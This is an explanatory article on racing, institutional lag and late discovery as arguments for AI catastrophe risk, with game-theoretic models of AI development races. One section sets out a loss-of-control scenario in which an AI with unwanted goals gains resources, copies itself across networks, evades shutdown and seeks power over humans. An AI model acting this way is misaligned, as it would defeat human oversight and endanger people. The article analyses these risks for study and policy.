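# Racing, institutional lag and late discovery of harms as arguments for AI catastrophe risk

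## The three arguments and their premises

Dangerous technologies usually become safer because companies lose customers when their products hurt people, governments write and enforce rules, and people learn from accidents. Three arguments give reasons to expect these safeguards to fail for artificial intelligence (AI). Competition may reward developers who take less care, AI may improve faster than laws and regulators can adapt, and people may recognise its harms only once it is in use everywhere.

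In these arguments, catastrophe means the death or permanent disempowerment of a large share of humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. The companies they concern are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Several works make the arguments side by side. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and AIs that escape control. It gives racing its own chapter and covers late discovery under organisational risks, as one reason why accidents are hard to avoid. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes all three arguments in a few pages and was published in *Science* in May 2024. The most recent work to present all three is the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and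 colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. It describes racing, lag and late discovery as difficulties for policymakers and does not use them to argue that catastrophe should be expected.

### Racing

In the racing argument, a race is a contest in which finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, and competitors can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

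1. The first developer to reach a new level of AI capability gains much more than the second.
2. Safety work costs speed, so a developer that does less of it arrives sooner.
3. Part of the danger that a hasty developer creates falls on other people, and the developer leaves that part out of its calculation.
4. Therefore each competitor takes more risk than the competitors would choose if they decided together.

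A *hazard* is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. A house with bad wiring might have a fire hazard of 1% a year, meaning that if it is still standing at the start of a year, it has a 1% chance of catching fire that year. The chance of a fire over thirty years is then about 26%.

An *externality* is a harm or risk that someone's action imposes on others, so the person acting has little reason to take it into account. A driver who speeds down a residential street gets home sooner, but pedestrians bear much of the danger. In a race between AI developers, the hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on everyone else.

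An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. It can last even if nobody likes it. When the front rows at a concert stand up, for example, the rows behind them stand too. Soon the whole audience is standing and sees no better than before, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises lead to the conclusion. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Skipping a month of tests raises a developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points, at its rival's expense, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200. If only one developer skips the tests, it gains 10 on average from the better chance of winning and loses 2 from the added risk. Both therefore skip them. Their advantages cancel out, and the extra two-point chance of disaster leaves each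 with an average loss of 4 compared with both testing. A developer that resumed testing alone would do worse, with an average loss of 12. Outsiders also bear the added risk, though they had no chance of winning the prize.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Other payoffs produce an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to be restrained, and racing otherwise. A believable promise can be enough to stop the race in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma neither side has a reason to keep a promise unless somebody changes the payoffs.

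The argument fails in this example if each developer would lose more than 1,000 in the disaster, because skipping the tests would then lose it more on average than the 10 it hoped to gain, and both would test. Hendrycks and colleagues use a military case to explain why anyone would race towards a disaster that would strike them too. Leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back may accept a 10% chance of human extinction, because they regard defeat as the end of everything anyway. Among companies, they argue, firms with rigorous safety procedures are slower, and competition pushes even firms that would like to take more care to race. They conclude that if an existential catastrophe happens, meaning one from which humanity could not recover, the most likely reason will be that competitors never agreed to end their races. They present this as their own view and give no estimate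 to support it.

The premise that the danger falls on others fails in some industries. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) give the example of drug companies, which compete hard and have strong reasons to reach the market early but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators reject drugs that lack extensive testing, and a company that harms patients faces massive liability, so the company bears much of the risk it creates. Grey and Segerie say AI developers face few such rules. Whether the racing argument holds for AI therefore depends partly on how soon institutions introduce them.

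### Institutional lag

Institutional lag is the delay between a change in technology and an effective response by law, regulators, courts or norms. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem.

1. AI capability grows faster than institutions respond to it.
2. AI capability that no effective rule governs can do great harm.
3. Therefore there will be periods in which AI can do great harm and no institution is ready to prevent it.

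In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. As an example of regulation falling behind, they describe rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which the threshold does not count. Such a rule can therefore miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

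Forecasting errors contribute to institutional lag because institutions plan for the progress they expect. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would correctly answer 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%. Grey and Segerie see a persistent pattern of underestimation, but in their figures for the following year, the results on two tests fell fairly close to the middle of the organiser's forecast, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

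Institutions need something effective in place before serious harm arrives, but they do not have to change as fast as the technology does. Even a slow legislature can act in time if the harm is slower. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues propose that governments gain time by writing strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They evidently think good design can shorten the lag.

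### Late discovery

Late discovery means that people recognize a technology's harm only after it is in wide use, either because nobody knew about it or because people ignored the warnings. Rules written in advance work only for harms that somebody has foreseen.

1. People usually recognise a technology's harms only after it has come into wide use.
2. By then the technology is hard to withdraw or change.
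3. Therefore correction comes late, when much of the harm has already happened, if it comes at all.

Scholars of technology call this pairing the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, before its effects are known, but it has become hard to change by the time they are.

To support the claim that people recognize harms late, Hendrycks and colleagues list lead in paint and petrol, asbestos, the coolant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the drug thalidomide, among others. These examples show that late discovery happens, but showing that it *usually* happens would also require counting the harms that people caught early, which people don't tend to remember as disasters.

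A more direct reason to expect late discovery of harms from AI is that a model's abilities emerge in training; engineers do not write them in line by line. Bengio and colleagues note in *Science* that developers often discover such abilities only after deployment. Tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails at a task in testing may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further refinement.

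How hard an AI model is to withdraw depends on how its developer released it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still switch it off, though this causes disruption. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to all the services built on it, and repairing the fault after release disrupts those services.

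### The separate premise about danger

The three arguments support one another, but one can hold even if another fails. A race leaves less time for testing that might reveal a harm early. While harms stay hidden, legislators lack grounds to act. The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". Without rules, the incentives to race stay the same. However, Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl reactor disasters happened under little competitive pressure, so an end to racing would not make AI safe.

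The three arguments explain why a danger would go uncorrected, but none of them shows that AI is dangerous. Two pizza chains that promise delivery within half an hour satisfy every premise of the racing argument: the faster chain wins the customers, careful driving takes longer, and pedestrians bear part of the risk. The conclusion also follows, but the resulting harm is only some additional road accidents. Lead and asbestos fit the argument from late discovery very well, and they did enormous harm, but nothing close to killing a large share of humanity. The lag argument does contain a premise about "great harm", but it assumes that harm without showing it, and great harm can fall far short of catastrophe. Grey and Segerie also separate these factors from the source of the danger, classifying races, coordination failures and unpredictability as "risk amplifiers" that operate independently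 of any particular AI capability.

Each argument therefore needs a further premise: *AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because people misuse it.*

Bengio and colleagues describe step by step how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. Developers train an AI system by rewarding it, and the reward usually captures only part of what they want, so the system may learn to pursue something else. Training also never covers every situation the system will meet later. A system with unwanted goals and enough skill at hacking, persuasion and planning could gain money and influence, copy itself across computer networks and evade attempts to stop it. It might not need to seize power, since companies and armies that fear being outcompeted may hand over decisions and check them less. Hendrycks and colleagues base their version on three premises, which they call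 "plausible but not certain": people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal); perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones that still look good enough to use; and some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

Experts disagree about this route. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists conditions that must all hold: AI systems must have the abilities to undermine human control, they must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report's sources for the sceptical view include *AI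 and the Falling Sky*, by Jecker and colleagues (2024), and a survey of AI risk scepticism by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023). Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control would require. Such judgements go out of date quickly, because the length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had, according to the report, doubled about every seven months since 2019.

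Misuse requires only a capable AI system and a person who intends harm; the system itself need not have unwanted goals. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them known nerve agents and others new. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, let alone a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about engineered diseases, because pathogens spread by themselves. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers, as opposed to a lack of knowledge, still hinder novices.

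## A model of competition that lowers safety

How much a race lowers safety depends on how many competitors take part, how badly each wants to beat the others, and how much they know about one another. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of these factors. The paper was first a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI races extend its model.

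### The set-up

1. There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
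4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

In the model, e stands for *enmity*, which measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

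The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That seldom changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1.

In this model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is a strong assumption. The percentages below show how the risk changes when the race changes, and are not forecasts.

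### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- It wins more often. Its score rises by ε, which carries it past the best rival if that rival was less than ε ahead. The chance of this is ε/µ, however many teams there are. A team's own victory is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
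- It causes more disasters. With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely, by ε, to end in disaster. The loss is ε/n.

If the gain is larger, teams cut their safety further, and if the loss is larger, they raise it. They settle where se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

When µ is at least en, cutting corners does not pay and every team takes full precautions.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5. Starting from full safety, a team that lowers s by 0.01 gains an average of 0.67% of the prize from a better chance of winning and loses 0.5% from the added risk of disaster, so it cuts safety. Both teams end up at s = 0.75, with a 25% chance of disaster. Each still wins the race half the time, but its average payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375.

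A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety s = x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, or full safety if x is at least k. Weak teams cut safety the most because they rarely win, so they lose little in expectation by making a win more dangerous. In the example k is 2, so each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

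If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety is t, the runner-up must choose a safety below t − Δ to overtake, so winning would be worth at most t − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)t. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as t is no more than Δ/e, and the leader takes precautions up to that level. With e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.5 are 0.5 apart on average, and the risk is about 52%. It is slightly more than half because safety cannot exceed 1 even when the lead does.

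The general formulas for the probability of disaster are:

| Each team knows | Threshold for µ | Risk below the threshold | Risk at or above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody's capability | en | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 |
| only its own | k = e(n − 1) + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| everyone's | e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

### Changing the number of teams and the enmity

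Putting other numbers into the formulas gives these risks:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Lower enmity always helps, because it shrinks the difference between winning and losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Bova and colleagues study promises by firms to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the two teams in the example pledge half the prize to causes whose success they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk with public capabilities falls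 from 52% to 36%. But the teams must trust the winner to pay, and a firm that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal action to enforce its pledge.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team in a field of five wins only a fifth of the time. Making its own victory more dangerous therefore lowers its expected payoff less than it would in a smaller field, while its chance of overtaking a rival by cutting corners stays the same. When capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

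The exception is in the last two rows, where teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Going from two teams to five makes each team more reckless, raising the capability below which it cuts corners from 1.5 to 3. But the best of five teams is likely to be near the top of the capability range, where even a reckless team cuts corners only slightly. This second effect slightly outweighs the first at µ = 4, and it grows with µ.

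Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners would help it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this condition, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now publish test scores with each model they release, so they know much more about where they stand.

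### Does safety cost speed?

Subtracting s from c assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and many do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list testing, research into social effects, delayed releases and abandoned projects as examples. Safety can also reduce a model's ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason better made it less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning.

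Some safety methods barely reduce a model's usefulness, though. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers improved a model's behaviour by adding synthetic data to its ordinary training material, with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such results, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

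Safety can even be a competitive advantage. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. This reply works for faults that customers notice and care about. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. Customers will complain within days if a company's chatbot gets invoices wrong, but they have no way to notice a small chance that the same model would help someone make a pathogen.

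It is also not always clear that easy safety gains make models safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability and training compute, so a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

The assumption therefore seems too strong for precautions in general but about right for some of the important ones. Even a reckless team will take a precaution that improves its product, so the model applies only to precautions that don't, such as extra months of testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives such testing as an example of how a developer can lose market share to less cautious competitors.

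### What if teams can react to one another?

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually lowering their safety in response to each other, but they calculate only the end point. No team in the model can see that a rival is being careful and be careful in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms make their choices over time, and players in the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponents' behaviour.

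*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which strategies evolve as developers imitate those that earn the most. The race has many rounds, with a small reward for leading in each round and a large prize at the end. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and others start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Careless developers move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

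In long races, the rewards of each round outweigh the prize at the end, and the careful and copying strategies tend to win. Short races are more dangerous. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, it spreads whenever the chance of a setback is below 78%. Developers would all do better being careful whenever that chance is above 33%, so between 33% and 78% carelessness spreads even though it leaves them all worse off.

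Han and colleagues find that careless development gives the higher average payoff when the chance of catastrophe is below 33%, and they warn that regulation could do harm in that range. But that average covers only the developers. People outside the race would have good reason to object to the careless development of a technology with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

### Does the leader take everything?

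In the original model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1m)), where m measures how decisive a lead is and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The leader wins 52% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as that of Armstrong and colleagues.

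Luck makes the race safer because states gain less from cutting corners when an advantage may not count. It also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn they are close. When small leads are decisive, the second effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Otherwise it is safer. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. The finding that openness is dangerous therefore depends on how much luck is involved in AI research, which nobody has measured.

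There may also be no single prize. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. Without a single prize, the competitive pressure would be weaker, though closely matched companies would still gain from speed. In the model, the weaker pressure would appear as lower enmity.

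### Who bears the disaster?

In the model, a disaster is worth 0 to every team, so the winner suffers no more than the losers. This assumption is wrong for ordinary accidents where liability and regulation are as strict as they are for drug companies. It becomes more accurate as the disaster gets worse, because there might be no court left to make the winner pay damages after a catastrophe that killed much of humanity.

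Another problem is that, in the model, disaster is never worse for a team than a bitter rival's success. Suppose disaster were worse for each team by a further third of the prize's value. The benefit of winning instead of losing would stay the same, but each extra bit of risk would do a third more harm. In the example with two ignorant teams, that is just enough to bring both back to full safety.

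Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explore this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that either race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. If the harm is great enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If it is somewhat smaller, the race can become an assurance game. As in the older findings, the temptation to race is greatest between near-equals and grows with the winner's advantage.

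*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody. In its model, a competitor that waits faces the same danger from its rival, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, holding back can help, because a careful team that wins makes the outcome safer.

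In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, which probably makes the model too optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both teams' precautions count equally, safety in the example with two ignorant teams falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%.

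### Compute prices and the number of firms

Unlike teams in the original model, those in Jensen and colleagues' model can buy more capability. They buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. Whether expensive compute makes the race safer depends on how quickly systems become harder to make safe as they become more powerful. If the difficulty rises fast enough, higher prices make the race safer, because adding compute makes disaster more likely. For example, doubling all the compute in the race can lower the odds of avoiding disaster by 29%. If the difficulty rises only slowly, cheaper compute makes the race safer.

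In the model, a subsidy so large that nobody else can compete lets the favoured developer stop worrying about rivals and spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can reduce safety, even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than the others, because its rivals may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, and did not prove that they always hold.

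*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

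The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a disaster would strike a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

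## Races in which disaster strikes every competitor

The racing argument assumes that developers accept danger for the sake of winning. But a catastrophe that killed much of humanity would probably kill the developers too, including the winner, so self-interest alone might make them slow down.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) develops this objection with a few small games. In an ordinary arms race, each side loses one unit by building weapons, and a side that is better armed than its rival takes ten units from it. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. If building instead destroys everything both sides own, neither side gains by building, even against a rival that builds.

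Few people are that pessimistic about AI, so Grace also considers a game in which building brings a 50% chance of destruction, and survivors divide the gains as before. If its rival holds back, a side loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If its rival builds, it loses six units by building too and ten by holding back. Each side therefore does best by copying the other. With Grace's payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and above 90% building is never the better choice. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up, and concludes only that AI is not obviously an arms race.

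People can race without a good reason, so the fact that many companies are hurrying does not show that they have one. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to enemy cities, each rushing to be first to pull a wooden horse through its own gates without knowing whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers. If the race is a mistake, better information could end it. In 2022, Grace gave the example that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because hardly anybody would gain from eating it.

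### A two-player table

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or to pace. Pacing means developing more slowly than they could, so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 1. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. But any racing creates some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so every payoff except the one for mutual pacing must be multiplied by the chance of survival.

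| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Both pace | Lone racer | Lone racer's rival | Both race | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | both race |
| 40% | 40% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | both race, or both pace |
| 40% | 75% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | both pace |

At a 20% risk of disaster, a developer whose rival paces gets 2.4 by racing and 2 by pacing. If its rival races, the developer gets 1.6 by racing and 0.8 by pacing. Racing is better in either case, so both race and get 1.6 each, when they could have had 2 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though a disaster would leave both with nothing.

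When the risk of disaster is 40%, racing alone yields an average payoff of 1.8, compared with 2 if both developers pace, so a developer that expects its rival to pace will pace too. A developer that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing yields 1.2 and pacing yields only 0.6. The game becomes an assurance game once the risk exceeds one third, the point at which a lone racer's average payoff falls to 2.

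In the last row, a second racer raises the risk from 40% to 75%. Joining a race is now worth 0.5 and staying out is worth 0.6, so a developer does better by pacing, whatever its rival does. This is the only row in which self-interest is enough to stop the race without trust between developers.

### When the rival will race anyway

Grace's objection works well against a developer whose rival would hold back, but less well against one whose rival won't. In the table's 40% case, the danger reduces the payoffs from joining the race and staying out by the same proportion, so joining remains twice as good, as it would at a 90% risk.

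*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect. In its more elaborate model, competitors may release an AI system even though each expects to lose by it on average, and they do so under a wider range of conditions when the disaster would be worse. The paper concludes that smaller disasters would not slow the race either, since the winner would still take everything. It contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the expected harm from AI going wrong exceeds the advantage of moving first. Competitors in the 2025 model choose before the race begins, while those in *Strategic Preemption* assume that their rival is already speeding up. These two situations correspond to the two equilibria in the table's 40% case.

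The cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no danger. With these payoffs, staying out becomes the better choice only if the second racer cuts the chance of survival by more than half. Two independent risks of 40% each would not be enough, because they combine to a 64% risk and joining the race would still have a payoff of 0.72, against 0.6 for staying out. The 75% in the last row therefore rests on the assumption that two racers make each other more reckless, for example by leaving each other less time for tests.

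A developer may also be able to make its rival safer. In another of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the value of a developer's safety work carries over to the rival. AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Putting all its effort into safety cuts the developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but it should still do so, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace does not think these models describe reality well, but they show that racing can be a mistake even against a rival that will never slow down. The result would reverse if the rival ignored other people's safety research or if its victory were much worse.

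When states race, the prize is usually military. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the standard case for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, as that case assumes, then a state about to lose the race has a strong motive for war, and the race also makes loss of control more likely. Roussel and colleagues read this as an argument that the contest is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Their own model adds an asymmetric case in which the leading state fears catastrophe and pauses, and the state behind takes the chance to overtake it.

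### Firms that can change speed

AI developers can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that do this. In the model, safety (the state of safety research and society's preparations) improves at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety. While it is ahead, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

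Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always develop at top speed. In the other, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at the speed of safety. If one firm is ahead, it eventually waits for the other to catch up, provided that waiting pays. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is:

- At a low hazard, the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
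- At an intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- At a high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These are the same three situations as in the table, but the model also gives the boundaries between them. Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at top speed, and β the rate at which they shrink when its rival develops at top speed. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g)α.

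If both firms switch from pacing to racing, each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. Racing together is worth more to them than pacing together when the hazard is below that rate. The upper boundary comes from the case of a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than that. If the hazard rises during the race, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

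Suppose developing at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year, while safety improves at half of top speed. The boundaries are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year. A hazard of 4% a year is too low to stop the race, even though it amounts to a 55% chance of disaster over twenty years. The firms accept this because they value early profits more than late ones and count only their own losses. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

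When safety progresses faster, firms have more reason to pace, because they give up less by moving at the speed of safety. Patient firms also have more reason to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst of the danger comes later in the race. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leading firm keeps racing even when the hazard is high enough for firms to pace from a safe start. It would lose growth by waiting, and the danger would continue while it waited.

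### Progress that rivals cannot see

In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by hiding each firm's progress from its rival for a fixed period. A firm can then race in secret and, by the time its rival finds out, have a lead that the rival cannot close. If progress stays hidden for six months and safety improves at half of top speed, the lead equals three months of development at top speed.

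At a low hazard, secrecy changes nothing because the firms would not pace anyway. At a high hazard, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the secret lasts, because a firm that broke away would lose more from the danger than it gained. In between, pacing survives only if the secret is short enough, and secrecy does the most harm where the firms barely prefer pacing. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 12% a year, pacing survives a secret of up to about three years at a hazard of 6% a year, but only up to seven months at 5.2%.

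Both firms racing is always an equilibrium in this version too. A firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down if it is level with a rival that will race regardless. Openness can sustain an agreement to pace, but does not by itself get the firms to start pacing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company. A firm that proves it is not racing in secret removes its rival's reason to race in secret.

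### Delayed detection and trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from developing AI and ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard outweighs what one more step would add to its profits if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue. Competition may still lead the firms to go further than a monopolist would.

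If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, never stopping becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to come eventually. With faster detection the firms do stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so both continue past the point where they should have stopped. This overshoot shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

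In the paper's numerical example, a race lasts one year on average before disaster strikes, but never stopping is an equilibrium only if firms take more than fifteen years on average to detect that a rival has stopped. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while racing forever is worth little more than one year's. A firm will therefore stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice and stop too before disaster strikes.

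Doubts about the rival do more damage. Each firm may suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose detection takes two years on average in the same example. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* then give these results:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| below about 9% | both race until disaster |
| about 9% to 17% | rational firms may stop at once, or may never stop |
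| above about 17% | stopping is possible, and endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows |

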